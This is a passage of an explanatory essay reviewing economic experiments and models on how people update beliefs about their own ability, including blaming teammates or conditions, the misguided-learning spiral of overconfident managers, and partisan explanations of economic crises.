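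The average asymmetry could also be zero because optimists and pessimists cancel each other out. Barron estimated weights for each person and found no sizeable group of either kind. Thaler found no sign of such groups for news about the world. In Buser and colleagues' experiment, however, people did differ. Someone one standard deviation more asymmetric than average ended more than 20 points more confident after three good and three bad signals. But a student's asymmetry on one test barely predicted the same student's asymmetry on another, with correlations between −0.04 and 0.15. The tendency to update too little was more consistent across tests, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.37. It was also stronger on tests of skills that students considered important for their studies, while asymmetry was not.

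### How much overconfidence can this explain?

Suppose a student in the bottom half starts 60% confident that she is in the top half, and receives twelve signals that are each right two-thirds of the time. She can expect four good signals and eight bad ones, and by Bayes' rule she should then be 9% confident. If she weighted the signals as Drobner and Goerg's students did after reading that the test was a poor measure, with a δ of 1, she would be 22% confident. If she weighted them as the students did who read that the test mattered, she would still be 49% confident.

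An asymmetry of this size can therefore greatly delay the correction of a mistaken belief but can't prevent it. The student gets two bad signals for every good one, so her confidence will keep falling unless she gives good news more than twice the weight of bad news. The students who read that the test mattered gave good news only about 1.7 times the weight. Similarly, the overconfident trader eventually recovered if his bias was moderate.

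Updating too little from both good and bad news also delays the correction of overconfidence, and in beliefs about ability the evidence for it is more consistent than the evidence for asymmetric updating. In Buser and colleagues' experiment, average confidence was 54% before the six signals and 55% after, although beliefs came to match people's actual ranks more closely. But updating too little also keeps underconfident people underconfident, so it can preserve overconfidence without explaining where it came from. Giving good news more weight than bad could create overconfidence, but only if people do so often enough in the parts of life they care about, and the laboratory results are too mixed to establish that. Outside the laboratory, people can also forget bad news or blame it on something else, so they may stay overconfident even if they would weigh a clear signal fairly.

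## What do people do when they and something else could both be at fault?

When a bad result has more than one possible cause, people often protect their opinion of themselves, but not always by blaming the other cause. Economists have studied this by adding a second unknown, such as a teammate's score or a messenger's honesty, to the experiments on good and bad news.

### Sharing a result with a teammate

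In *What to Blame?*, Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2024) gave people feedback that depended on both their own ability and a teammate's. According to the University of Portsmouth's *How we distort our beliefs about others for convenience* (2024), 426 students took a computerised quiz. Some had a human partner who had taken the same quiz, and others had a virtual robot. They heard how well the team had done and judged both their own performance and their partner's. Later they could swap their partner for a randomly selected one before judging again.

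Students with a human partner gave good feedback more weight than bad, both when they judged themselves and when they judged their partner. This differs from blaming the conditions, which here include the partner. A student who blamed the conditions for a bad result would lower her opinion of her partner too much and her opinion of herself too little.

Suppose a student thinks that she and her partner each had a 50% chance of doing well. The team gets good feedback 90% of the time if both did well, 50% if only one did, and 10% if neither did. The table shows what she would believe after one result if she followed Bayes' rule, if wishful thinking made her double the odds she gave to having done well, and if she gave bad feedback half weight.

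| | She did well, after bad feedback | Partner did well, after bad feedback | She did well, after good feedback | Partner did well, after good feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | 30% | 30% | 70% | 70% |
| Wish about herself | 46% | 27% | 82% | 68% |
| Bad feedback at half weight | 38% | 38% | 70% | 70% |

A wish to think well of herself makes her underrate her partner after either result, like someone who blames a teammate for failure and takes the credit for success. If she is convinced that she did well, she will think a bad result was probably his fault and a good one needed less help from him. The students with human partners were more like the last row, where she overrates them both after bad feedback. Coutts, Gerhards and Murad (2018) titled an early version of the work *No one to blame: Biased belief updating without attribution*.

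The students' decisions about switching fit the same row. A random replacement has a 50% chance of having done well, so after bad feedback an unbiased student would expect to gain 20 percentage points by switching. A student who blamed her partner would expect to gain 23 points, and one who gave the feedback half weight would expect only 12. If students switched only for a gain of at least 15 points, only the third would keep her partner. In the experiment, students with a human partner were too hesitant to switch, even when a new partner might have been more skilled. If they had privately blamed their partners but rated them kindly anyway, they would have had good reason to switch.

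This is the reverse of what some economic theory predicts. In the model in *Experimentation with Self-Serving Attribution Biases* (2021), overconfident people blame outside factors for their failures and are too easily dissatisfied with their environment. Both results are possible because overconfidence makes people blame a partner more, while underweighting bad news makes them blame everyone less. If the student had started out 90% sure that she did well and followed Bayes' rule, one bad result would have cut her confidence in her partner to 21%, compared with 30% in the table.

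### Replacing the teammate with chance

In a follow-up experiment, Coutts and colleagues replaced the teammate with a "random fundamental", a quantity set by chance. The bias disappeared, and participants gave good and bad feedback similar weight. Their own ability was still in question and the result still had two possible causes, so a wish to think well of oneself and a second possible cause are not enough to produce the bias. Participants in the two experiments might have differed, but a further experiment confirmed that people distorted their beliefs more when outcomes came from human actions.

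It is unclear why a human partner matters so much. Zahra Murad suggests that people overrate colleagues to justify delegating work to them, which spares the delegator extra effort and the risk of exposing their own weaknesses. That may happen in offices, but the students judged their partners after taking the quiz.

People may be reluctant to think badly of someone else, but that alone would make them too hard on themselves. In the example, if the student wished only that her partner had done well, her confidence in herself would fall to 27%. If she wished that both of them had done well, and each wish doubled the odds, she would put both chances at 42%, which looks more like what the students did. But then her wish about herself should have remained when chance replaced the partner, and participants in that experiment showed no bias.

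Murad also says overconfidence seems to be less of a problem when employees work with "a robot or an AI tool". But a quantity set by chance is a poor substitute for an AI tool, since people have opinions about how good such tools are. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Participants imagined a team that made a morally serious mistake, with no good reason to blame one member more than the other. They held the human more responsible when the other member was an AI than when it was another human, even when they imagined themselves as the human. This suggests people are less willing to excuse themselves when they work with a machine. But the study concerns moral responsibility for an imagined mistake, and people could accept that responsibility without thinking less of their ability.

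People do sometimes blame machines and chance. The students in Mayer and her colleagues' experiment learned less from scores they thought a computer had altered, and Okamoto and colleagues found that players blamed chance for their misses in the mole game. In both experiments, participants decided after each result whether the outside cause had interfered at all, and they could disregard the whole result if they thought it had. In *What to Blame?*, chance affected every result, so each result was still some evidence about the participant's own ability. People may find it easier to blame an outside cause when it lets them dismiss a result completely than when it explains only part of it.

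### Doubting the source

People who receive bad news can also distrust its source. To measure how much their wishes affect this distrust, Thaler gave about 1,000 Americans messages from a source that always told the truth or one that always lied. In each message, the source told them whether their answer to a factual question was too high or too low. One of the questions was about how well they had done in the experiment.

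Suppose a woman thinks she is equally likely to have beaten more or fewer than 60 out of 100 other people, and she receives a message saying that she beat more. The truthful source would send this message if she had beaten more than 60, and the lying source would send it if she had beaten fewer. She considers these equally likely, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the message gives her no evidence about which source sent it.

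Participants still trusted flattering news about their performance more than unflattering news. On nine political and social topics, they thought messages that favoured their party were 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that went against it (standard error 0.6 points). Their trust in messages about neutral topics fell between the two. Thaler repeated the experiment a year later with new participants and found the same pattern.

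Participants also trusted false messages that reinforced their mistakes more than true messages that corrected them, but only on topics where Thaler expected them to prefer a particular answer. If someone's estimate is already too far in the direction they prefer, a message that the answer lies even further that way is false, but they would like it to be true.

Thaler checked whether people had misstated their estimates and judged that this was unlikely to explain the results. Misstatements could matter because a man who modestly reports a lower score than he expects would have good reason to believe that he did better than he reported.

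Avtar and Ballyk (2026), whose work Qiao describes, gave people news about themselves from one of two sources, one more informative than the other. People misjudged which source the news came from in the direction that favoured their self-image. They did this more when knowing the source mattered more for what they should conclude, which seems to be when the mistake protects them most. For example, it matters a great deal whether a critic is right 90% of the time or is guessing, but very little whether the critic is right 70% or 68% of the time.

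### Deciding whether bad news is really new

When two colleagues criticize a speaker's talk, she has less to worry about if the second was only repeating the first. If both praise it, she would like to think they formed their opinions separately. In *Motivated Mislearning*, Bolte and Fan (2022) tested whether people's wishes affect their judgment of whether a second opinion is independent of the first. They gave people an intelligence test and then two messages about whether they had scored in the top half. The first message came from a report that was right two-thirds of the time. The second was equally likely to repeat that report or to come from a new one of the same accuracy.

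When the two messages agree, the second is probably a repeat. A repeat always agrees with the first message, but a new report would agree only five times in nine for someone who started out 50% confident. That person should therefore put the chance that the second message is new at 5/14, or about 36%. For other starting beliefs, the correct probability lies between 25% and 40%.

The 444 people who received two matching messages mostly overestimated the chance that the second message was new. Those with two good messages put it 4 percentage points higher than those with two bad ones, after Bolte and Fan adjusted for test scores and the correct answer. The difference disappeared in a comparison group whose messages were about a randomly drawn ball, which suggests that people wanted good news to count twice. But when Bolte and Fan asked people simply to guess whether the second message was new,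 they found no such difference.

The bias also had almost no effect on what people believed about themselves. They gave two good messages a weight of 0.64 and two bad ones a weight of 0.62, and the difference was not statistically significant. Bolte and Fan calculate that even a 5-point error about whether the message was new would change these weights by at most 0.03. They suggest the effect could be larger when people hear from many sources that may be repeating each other.

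People may also choose feedback that is easy to discount. In *Protecting the Ego*, Castagnetti and Schmacker (2020) let participants choose the kind of feedback they would get about their rank on an intelligence test. Participants chose kinds that made bad news less noticeable, and then changed their beliefs less when they received such news. They did not underweight less noticeable bad news when it was about a random number. An experimenter who assigns the feedback would miss this part of the bias.

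### Choosing one explanation or averaging over several

In the experiments so far, the participants knew how each possible cause worked. Qiao used two carts to recreate the position of the investor who can't tell whether the market is normal. Each cart held two urns, labelled X and Y, containing purple and orange balls. A computer picked a cart and one of its urns, then drew a ball. Participants saw the ball's colour and estimated the chance that it came from an X urn. They knew what was in every urn but not which cart the computer had picked. In some tasks, the same colour made X more likely in one cart and Y more likely in the other.

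In half of the experiment, participants earned the same amount whichever urn the computer had picked. Qiao used their answers from that half to infer how they reasoned. Of the 193 participants, 68% seemed to average over the two carts, as Bayes' rule requires, and 17% seemed to pick the cart that best fitted the ball and ignore the other. Qiao classified the rest as "non-movers".

In the other half, participants earned more if the urn was X. This raised estimates of X by 8.4 percentage points among those who picked one cart and by 0.5 points among those who averaged. The overall rise was 1.7 points, so those who picked one cart, about a sixth of the participants, accounted for most of it.

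The earlier example of the investor shows how a small wish can have such a large effect. A losing year is 30 percentage points more likely in a normal market than in a craze if her method is unsound, and 28 points less likely if it is sound. The normal market therefore fits slightly better, but she switches to the craze if her wish multiplies the weight of the "sound" cases by more than 30/28, or about 1.07. If unsound methods lost in 80% of normal years instead of 60%, the multiplier would have to exceed about 1.8. Someone who averages never switches in this way, so their belief changes only gradually as the wish grows stronger.

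People who pick one explanation should therefore be most biased when the explanations fit almost equally well. Qiao's estimates point in that direction but are not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with only 33 such people. Participants reported only their beliefs about the urn, not which cart they had in mind, so the experiment can't show directly that they switched carts. They may instead have read the evidence from a single cart in a biased way.

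Qiao's participants wanted money, and their self-image was not at stake. Barron found no such bias when people knew which explanation was correct, and Thaler found none for good news unrelated to people themselves or their side. The people in Qiao's experiment who averaged across explanations fit those results. Competing explanations may let wanting money affect beliefs, but mainly in people who commit to one explanation.

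It is uncertain how many people pick the explanation that best fits the results. When Qiao allowed some groups to answer less consistently than others, about a third of participants fell into this best-fit group. Qiao reports that Aina and Schneider (2025) found this to be the most common approach in their experiment, which showed participants what each explanation implied. If most people do this outside the laboratory, an overall figure of 1.7 points may be too low.

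### Does ambiguity make the bias worse?

Heider and Kunda supposed that people have more room to believe what they like when the evidence is ambiguous. Engelmann and his colleagues found support for this in experiments on electric shocks and losses, where wishful thinking was stronger when the patterns were harder to identify. According to Qiao, the economist Guy Mayraz, who models wishful thinking as part of people's prior beliefs, found in 2011 that randomly assigned stakes shifted beliefs more when people were less certain.

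The same wish can change a belief more when the evidence is weak. If a wish doubles the odds of an answer, it raises a belief of 50% to 67%, but a belief of 95% only to about 97%. A larger effect on beliefs therefore doesn't require a stronger wish, and a wish can be hard to detect when the evidence is clear.

People may also interpret ambiguous results in line with what they already expect. In *Ambiguity and confirmation bias in reward learning*, Bhui (2022) gave participants only partial information about the outcomes of their choices. A Bayesian model explained their behaviour better than more traditional learning models. Bhui argues that using prior beliefs to interpret ambiguous outcomes can speed up learning, much as a statistician fills in missing data. More optimistic participants also interpreted ambiguous outcomes more favourably, which could be because they wanted good outcomes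 or because they had learned to expect them.

Hu and Papadokonstantaki (2025) found the opposite of what the ambiguity theory predicts. According to Qiao, they gave people feedback about themselves and varied what participants knew about its accuracy. Some knew exactly how accurate it was, some knew only how likely each level of accuracy was, and some knew neither. The asymmetry between good and bad news was strongest when people knew the exact accuracy and absent when it was ambiguous.

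The two sets of experiments used different kinds of ambiguity. Engelmann and his colleagues made it hard for people to tell what they were looking at, so someone could mistake a threatening pattern for a harmless one. Hu and Papadokonstantaki's participants could tell whether the news was good or bad, but not how reliable it was. A student who can't read a smudged grade may see the one she hopes for. If the grade is legible, she can't mistake a fail for a pass, but she can still doubt the grade if she doesn't know how carefully the teacher marks.

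Doubt about how reliable feedback is can also make people cautious. Suppose feedback might be right 60% of the time or 90% of the time, and a student who starts at 50% doesn't know which. If she is cautious, she may treat good news as 60% reliable and bad news as 90% reliable, rising to 60% or falling to 10%. If she believes what she likes, she may do the reverse, rising to 90% or falling to 40%. If both tendencies are equally strong, they could cancel out, and she would treat good and bad news alike despite her wishful thinking. Liang (2025) found that people responded less to reports from sources of uncertain accuracy than to reports of known accuracy, especially after good news, which fits with caution.

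When people are unsure what caused a result, they may also give all news less weight, which would make any asymmetry between good and bad news harder to detect. If someone normally gives good news a weight of 0.8 and bad news a weight of 0.5, and this uncertainty halves both, the gap falls from 0.3 to 0.15.

The experiments also differed in their stakes. Engelmann and his colleagues gave people something to fear, while Hu and Papadokonstantaki gave them feedback that affected their self-image. Fear may make people misread an unclear pattern, and pride may make them dispute clear feedback. If so, we couldn't predict either experiment's result from the other's.

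Complexity is also different from ambiguity. In *Sorting fact from fiction when reasoning is motivated*, Cefala, Kartal and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge news about politicised subjects such as climate change and public health. Their results suggest more motivated reasoning on more complex topics. Greater cognitive ability generally helped people tell true news from false, but on some topics it made the bias worse. People may also care more about some of these topics than others, so complexity may not be the cause. If it is, it may be because a complex topic offers more arguments to choose from, and people with greater cognitive ability are better at finding the ones they want.

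## Can blaming the conditions make a person's beliefs worse over time?

It can, if the person acts on the blame and the action makes the next result worse. A manager who is disappointed with her team might decide that her staff are unreliable and start checking everything they do. If the checking slows them down, the next results will be worse, and she will have what looks like new evidence against them. In most of the earlier experiments, participants' opinions had no effect on the results they saw next, so this couldn't happen.

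Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, worked out when blaming the conditions makes a person's beliefs worse over time. The learner in their model makes only one mistake. She is certain that she is more able than she is, and nothing changes her mind. Economists call this a misspecified belief, meaning a false assumption that the learner never questions and uses to interpret all her evidence. She may have formed the belief because she wanted to think well of herself, but that wish has no further effect on her learning. In everything else, she follows Bayes' rule.

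### A manager who overrates herself

One version of the model fits the manager. Her result in each period is

result = a + φ − L(e − φ) + noise

Here a is her ability, φ (phi, which had a different meaning in Thaler's formula) is how reliable her staff are, and e is how much freedom she chooses to give them. L is the loss from a mismatch between e and φ. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as they move apart, because reliable people work badly under close control and unreliable people work badly without it. She therefore does best by setting e equal to φ. She sees the result but not the loss, and her ability and her staff's reliability never change.

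Suppose her ability and her staff's reliability are both 0, so that the right amount of freedom is also 0 and produces an average result of 0. She is certain that her ability is 1. Each unit of mismatch costs 0.8. (The model needs a smooth loss curve, and this straight-line loss is the limit of such curves.)

If head office fixes the amount of freedom at 0, she expects an average result of 1 but gets 0. She doesn't doubt herself, so she blames her staff. Her belief about them settles at −0.56, where she predicts her results correctly (1 − 0.56 − 0.8 × 0.56 is about 0). This belief is wrong, but it does no harm because she can't act on it.

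The outcome is much worse if she can choose the amount of freedom. To see each step, suppose she keeps each policy long enough to learn its average result before changing it.

| Freedom she gives | Average result she expects | Average result she gets | What she then believes about her staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.56 |
| −0.56 | 0.44 | −0.44 | −1.05 |
| −1.05 | −0.05 | −0.84 | −1.49 |
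| −1.49 | −0.49 | −1.19 | −1.88 |
| … | … | … | … |
| −5 | −4 | −4 | −5 |

Every time she tightens control, the results fall further than she expected, and she concludes that her staff are worse than she thought. Her belief stops falling at −5, where she expects a result of −4 and gets it. Heidhues and colleagues call this a stable belief, one at which the average result no longer surprises the person who acts on it. She loses 4 in every period compared with the right policy, although she overrated herself by only 1. Her final belief about her staff is nine times as far from the truth as her belief was when she couldn't act on it.

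### Why underrating oneself does less harm

Suppose instead that the manager is certain her ability is −1. With freedom at 0, she expects −1 and gets 0, so she decides that her staff are better than she thought. Her first estimate of their reliability is far too high, at 5. This is the only value that would explain the result, because she thinks staff that good would be losing 4 under such tight control. But when she gives them a freedom of 5, she gets −4 instead of the 4 she expected, so she lowers her estimate to 0.56, the only value that would explain the new result. With freedom at 0.56, she expects −0.44 and gets −0.44, so this belief is stable, and she loses only 0.44 per period.

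Acting on a false belief worsens both managers' results, and both respond by thinking less of their staff. The manager who overrates herself already thought too little of them, so this response moves her further from the truth. The manager who underrates herself thought too much of them, so the same response corrects her view.

The second manager's loss is also limited. Her stable belief about her staff is above 0, so she must expect a result above −1. At a stable belief she gets the result she expects, so she loses less than 1, the amount by which she underrates herself. The first manager's loss has no such limit, as changing the penalty for a mismatch shows.

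| Cost of each unit of mismatch | Overrates herself by 1: final belief | Loss per period | Underrates herself by 1: final belief | Loss per period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | −5 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 0.9 | −10 | 9 | 0.53 | 0.47 |

When a wrong policy does more damage, the manager who overrates herself moves further from the truth rather than closer to it. The same policy produces worse results, and she has to think even less of her staff to explain them.

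### Why she doesn't notice

After many years at −5, the manager could check her beliefs against her records by subtracting the result she expected from each result she got and seeing whether the differences look like chance. Heidhues and colleagues prove that, in the long run, the differences have exactly the distribution that the noise should have. This check would therefore not reveal her mistake about herself, however much data she collected.

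It passes because she has stopped varying her policy. At a policy of −5, she believes that allowing a little more freedom, say by moving to −4, would lower her average result from −4 to −4.8. In fact, the move would raise her average to −3.2. If she tightened control to −6 instead, she would average −4.8, as she expects. So she can discover her mistake only by trying the change she thinks will do harm.

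Overrating oneself doesn't always lead to bad decisions. Suppose the result depended on the combined ability of the manager and her staff, and she was choosing how hard to work. She would overrate herself by 1 and underrate her staff by 1, so she would be right about the total and choose the right amount of effort. Being unable to tell her own ability from theirs would normally prevent her from learning, but here it protects her because the two errors cancel out. According to Heidhues and colleagues, the damage occurs when the best action depends much more on the conditions than on her own ability, or depends on the two in opposite ways. For example, a manager should delegate more if her staff are able and less if she is able herself.

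The model also gives reason to doubt that confidence sustains effort. A student who overrates himself and gets disappointing grades may decide that studying doesn't help much, and study less. His grades then fall by more than he expected, which seems to confirm his decision. Bénabou and Tirole's theory can still hold when effort helps able people much more than others. If effort helps everyone about equally, his overconfidence will mainly make him give up.

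A person who blames the conditions may also give up. Suppose the first manager could take another job worth −2. She should stay, because with the right policy her present job is worth 0. She stays at first because she expects 1. But once her opinion of her staff falls below −3, she expects less than −2 and leaves. She gives up a job that suits her because she thinks someone as good as she is should be getting better results.

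### What if people can change their minds about themselves?

The spiral depends on several assumptions. The conditions never change, the manager knows exactly how they affect her results, and some state of the conditions is always bad enough to explain what she sees. The most important assumption is that she never reconsiders her own ability, which Heidhues and colleagues defend as a simplified picture of people who are very reluctant to think less of themselves. They also show that a different bias has the same result. If the manager starts with an open mind about her ability, but in every period overestimates her contribution relative to her staff's by 2, she comes to overrate herself by 1 and ends up at −5 as before.

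The paper's real examples include managers who respond to a disappointing employee with tighter control and duller tasks, which discourages the employee further, and organisations that respond to poor performance by adding more and more bureaucracy. These cases resemble the model, but nobody measured whether the managers overrated themselves. Some of the employees may have been as bad at their jobs as their managers thought.

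*It's not my Fault! Self-Confidence and Experimentation* (Hestermann and Le Yaouanq, 2019) drops the assumption that self-belief is fixed. It is an earlier version of the 2021 article on overconfident people who are too easily dissatisfied. People in the model have too high or too low an opinion of themselves but don't rule out any possibility. They can also leave their environment for another chosen at random. Suppose half of all workplaces are good, and people succeed at the following rates.

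| | Good workplace | Bad workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Able person | 80% | 50% |
| Less able person | 50% | 20% |

A less able woman in a good workplace succeeds half the time, as does an able woman in a bad one, so she can't tell which she is, however long she stays. If she starts out 90% sure that she is able, she will still be 90% sure after a thousand results, and 90% sure that the workplace is bad. She leaves because she expects to succeed 62% of the time elsewhere. The true figure is 35%, so the move will probably leave her worse off. But she will eventually end up in a bad workplace and succeed only 20% of the time, which doesn't happen to able people. She will then know that she is less able, and that a workplace where she succeeds half the time is worth staying in.

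An able woman in a bad workplace also succeeds half the time. If she is 90% sure she is less able, she concludes the workplace is good. She expects to succeed only 38% of the time elsewhere, so she stays, unless she is patient enough to risk some bad years for a small chance of something better. If she stays, she never learns that she could succeed 80% of the time.

In this model, blaming the conditions eventually corrects overconfidence, because it leads people to move until they reach conditions they can't blame. Underconfident people can remain wrong forever because they are content with their conditions and don't move. Hestermann and Le Yaouanq point out that Heidhues and colleagues found the opposite for people who stay where they are.

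The two pairs of assumptions also give opposite accounts of people who keep changing jobs. Heidhues and colleagues suggest that these people learn little about themselves because each new job gives them something new to blame. In Hestermann and Le Yaouanq's model, people learn about themselves by changing jobs. A person who is 90% sure of her ability will change her mind after working in enough different places, while a person who is completely certain won't. Most people are presumably somewhere in between, so what they learn depends more on how stubborn they are than on how often they move.

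Hestermann and Le Yaouanq think their result fits the fact that researchers rarely find underconfident people outside the laboratory. People who doubt their ability avoid careers that depend on it, so they don't appear in studies of chief executives. That may be right, but researchers may also rarely find underconfident people because there are few of them.

Lemoine (2024), in *Rationally misplaced confidence*, gives another reason why overconfidence and underconfidence may fade at different speeds, even in people who follow Bayes' rule. How much people learn from a result depends on how hard they tried, which depends on how able they thought they were. Echenique and Li (2025), in *Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning*, study a case where other people hold the false belief. The whole market misjudges workers' ability, which distorts learning about how much effort achieves.

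### A guessing game in Bonn

Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022), in *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, turned the model into a game. They gave 171 men, mostly students at the University of Bonn, an intelligence test. A week later the men stated how they thought they had ranked. They then tried to guess hidden whole numbers between −10 and 10, with four guesses at each number. After each guess, a participant saw his payoff, which apart from a small random amount was

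payoff = 20 + 0.8 × (28.6 × rank + number − 0.48 × distance between guess and number)

Rank runs from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. The experimenters supplied precalculated tables, so a participant could look up the number using his guess, his payoff and the rank he believed he had. They advised everyone to guess 0 first.

Suppose the number is 0 and a participant overrates his rank by 10 percentage points. His first payoff is lower than he expected, so he uses the table and guesses about −2. That guess lowers his payoff again, so he guesses about −3, then −4. To check that this feedback loop was the cause, Götte and Kozakiewicz also ran rounds in which the feedback after the second and third guesses still depended only on the first.

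The table shows how far the average guess was above or below the hidden number.

| | Second guess | Third guess | Fourth guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident, feedback on each guess | −3.7 | −4.2 | −4.5 |
| Overconfident, feedback on first guess only | −3.1 | −2.7 | −2.7 |
| Underconfident, feedback on each guess | 3.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Underconfident, feedback on first guess only | 3.4 | 3.0 | 3.1 |

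Overconfident participants moved further from the truth only when their own guesses affected the feedback. Underconfident participants overshot and then corrected their error, and the correction was far larger when their guesses affected the feedback. The few participants who had judged their rank correctly found the number almost immediately. These results fit the model, although overconfident participants' errors were about 40% smaller than it predicts.

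Unlike the manager, the participants could have escaped the spiral by comparing their payoffs, as a careful Bayesian would. The man who moves from 0 to −2 expects his payoff to rise, but it falls. If he then settles on −3, he can check it against his first payoff and see that it doesn't fit. No number fits both payoffs unless he lowers his opinion of his rank. The random part of the payoff was too small to hide this, so a participant who kept following the spiral must have been reading each payoff on its own.

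Some participants did change their minds about themselves. By the end, overconfident participants overrated their rank by an average of 16.5 percentage points, down from 29.4, and 18% of them judged it correctly. Some of this change may not be learning, because some people who seem overconfident on one measurement have just answered carelessly and will seem less overconfident on the next.

A comparison with 155 other men, who played a year later, partly deals with that problem. Their payoffs depended on another person's rank instead of their own. Among those who overrated this person, 27% ended with a correct opinion, compared with 18% of those who overrated themselves. The pattern reversed among those who started with too low an opinion, of whom 18% corrected it when it was about someone else and 30% when it was about themselves. The overconfident also ended about 1.1 further from the hidden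 number when their payoffs depended on their own rank.

These differences are modest, and some are statistically significant only after adjusting for participants' ranks and initial errors. But they suggest that wanting to think well of oneself makes a false belief harder to give up. A false belief can start the spiral without this motive, since a weaker spiral also appeared when the rank was someone else's.

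### Longer and larger tests

In *Mental Models and Endogenous Learning*, Özyılmaz (2023) gave 128 people 1,000 periods to learn the quality of a single investment project, compared with the four guesses at each number that the Bonn participants had. Profits depended on both the project's quality and the participant's score on an intelligence test, and software showed participants what quality their results implied for each possible test score. Forty-two participants were overconfident in the strict sense that the model requires, meaning they gave no chance to their true score or anything lower.

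On a scale from 0 to 100, these 42 ended up investing about 10 points too little, while the others invested about the right amount. This supports the first part of the theory, that overconfident people become too pessimistic about the conditions. Some participants saw results from their own investments, and others saw results from a fixed investment of 100. The second part of the theory predicts a larger error in the first group. For example, suppose someone has a score of 40 but is certain that it is 80, and their project has a quality of 50. They should come to think the quality is 39 if they see results from the fixed investment, and 32 if they see results from their own. Özyılmaz found no such difference. The estimate was 1.6 points in the other direction, with a standard error of 4.7, so a true difference of 7 points in the predicted direction is still just possible.

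Another explanation is that participants became less certain. After 1,000 periods, 22% of overconfident participants gave some chance to their true score, which the model rules out. But 13% of those who had given their true score some chance at the start no longer did, so extensive experience didn't improve everyone's judgment.

In *Learning with Misspecified Models*, Galindo (2023) doubts that fixed self-belief is the main problem. She compared several theories in one experiment and found that biased updating best explained how most participants behaved. They credited good results to ability and blamed bad ones on the conditions. A smaller group behaved as if they were certain of their ability, or would switch to a different certainty only when the evidence strongly favoured it. Very few followed Bayes' rule throughout. Biased updating was just as common when people judged the ability of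 a stranger whose gender and nationality were all they knew. Galindo thinks the cause was different there, because participants who had underrated the stranger seemed to overcompensate. Even so, her results suggest a smaller role for self-image than the Bonn results do.

The largest experiment tested one step of the spiral, from blaming the conditions to working less. Drobner describes a simulated labour market that he and Yeşim Orhun ran online with 2,011 Americans. *The Dark Side of Overconfidence* (Drobner and Orhun, 2023) set out the design in advance. Participants took a 12-puzzle logic quiz and estimated their chance of being in the top half of a group of four. Two evaluators then each paid them either $2 or nothing. One paid according to whether they were in the top half, and the other tossed a coin, but participants didn't know which was which.

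Only people who got $2 from one evaluator and nothing from the other went on to the next stage, where they could decode up to 25 short texts for the first evaluator. They would earn 10 cents for each correct answer if this evaluator was the one who rewarded performance, and nothing if it was the coin-tosser. Before starting, they stated how likely they thought it was that the first evaluator rewarded performance.

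Suppose a woman is 80% sure that she was in the top half, when her true chance was 40%, and the first evaluator paid her nothing. By Bayes' rule, she should conclude that there is only a 20% chance that this evaluator rewards performance, so she will see little point in working. With an accurate opinion of herself, she would have said 60%. If the first evaluator had paid her $2, she would have said 80% instead of 40% and worked too hard. She can't learn anything about her own ability from the payments in either case, because people in the top and bottom halves are equally likely to get one payment of each kind. Drobner and Orhun designed the experiment this way so that any change in effort would come from beliefs about the evaluator and not from pride or disappointment.

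The researchers also gave some participants a quiz with easier puzzles, to raise their opinion of themselves. In a trial run, people who took the easier quiz overestimated their chance of being in the top half by 9 percentage points on average, while those who took the harder quiz underestimated it by 2.

Overconfident participants who had done badly decided that effort was not rewarded and worked less, and underconfident ones made the opposite mistake. *Misguided Effort* (2025) presents this as the first causal evidence that misjudging their own ability leads people to misjudge their conditions and then choose the wrong amount of effort. The experiment stopped after one choice of effort, so it shows how a spiral could start but not whether it would continue. Participants also had no chance to find a better evaluator.

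Drobner and Orhun plan to add that choice in an experiment with 2,000 people, which they registered in August 2026 as *Misguided Inference and Asymmetric Correction*. One manager will reward participants for beating others in a quiz, and another will pay a fixed rate. After the first round, participants will say whether they want to change managers, and half of them will get what they asked for. If Hestermann and Le Yaouanq are right, overconfident participants should be more eager to work for the manager they believe rewards performance, and should correct their opinion of themselves more than underconfident participants do.

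## How do partisans explain bad results under their own side?

Supporters of a government sometimes deny that its results are bad. When they do accept it, they tend to blame something other than the government. Blaming the wrong cause made the overconfident manager's results worse, but the same mistake has almost no consequences for a voter, because a single vote hardly ever decides who governs.

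### Denial and blame

Suppose unemployment rises while a voter's party is in office. She can insist that it has barely risen, or she can accept the rise and blame a slump in world trade. Political scientists call the first response selective evaluation and the second selective attribution. Both let her keep believing that her party governs well, but with selective attribution she can still agree with her opponents about how much unemployment rose.

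Martin Bisgaard's *Perceiving the Unobservable* (2016) reviews evidence that people rate the economy more highly when their own party is in power. Some may not mean what they say, since small payments for correct answers markedly reduce the gap between the parties. After Donald Trump won the 2024 election, Democrats became much more negative about the economy and Republicans much more positive, according to PsyPost's *Expressive responding not to blame for partisan economic views after Trump win*. Insincerity does not seem to explain this swing, which was larger than after earlier elections.

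People can also accept a figure but decide that it matters less. The Conversation's *A tale of two GDPs* describes partisans who change their ideas about how the economy works when stock prices conflict with their opinion of the economy. The students who played down an intelligence test after bad news about their scores did something similar.

### Agreeing on the facts in a crisis

Bisgaard studied what partisans do when the facts are too plain to deny. He used a monthly British survey that ran from 2004 to 2010, while Labour was in power. He dated the start of the financial crisis to September 2007, when customers of the bank Northern Rock rushed to withdraw their money.

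Before the crisis, Labour supporters rated the economy's performance over the past year more highly than Conservatives did. During the crisis both groups became gloomier, and the gap between them almost disappeared. The survey also asked people what affected the British economy most. After the run on Northern Rock, Conservatives became more likely to name the British government, and Labour supporters became less likely to. The finding about economic ratings is based on about 33,000 answers, and the finding about the government's influence on about 18,500.

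Labour supporters clearly saw the crisis, but the survey can't show why they and Conservatives blamed different causes. Some people who blamed the government may have stopped calling themselves Labour supporters, leaving behind those who did not blame it. Bisgaard checked for this kind of problem with a second survey that questioned the same people repeatedly. People may also have repeated what their party's leaders were saying. Because the crisis was worldwide, everyone had some reason to blame the British government less for it. Conservatives came to blame the government more, though they could reasonably have thought it had left Britain badly exposed.

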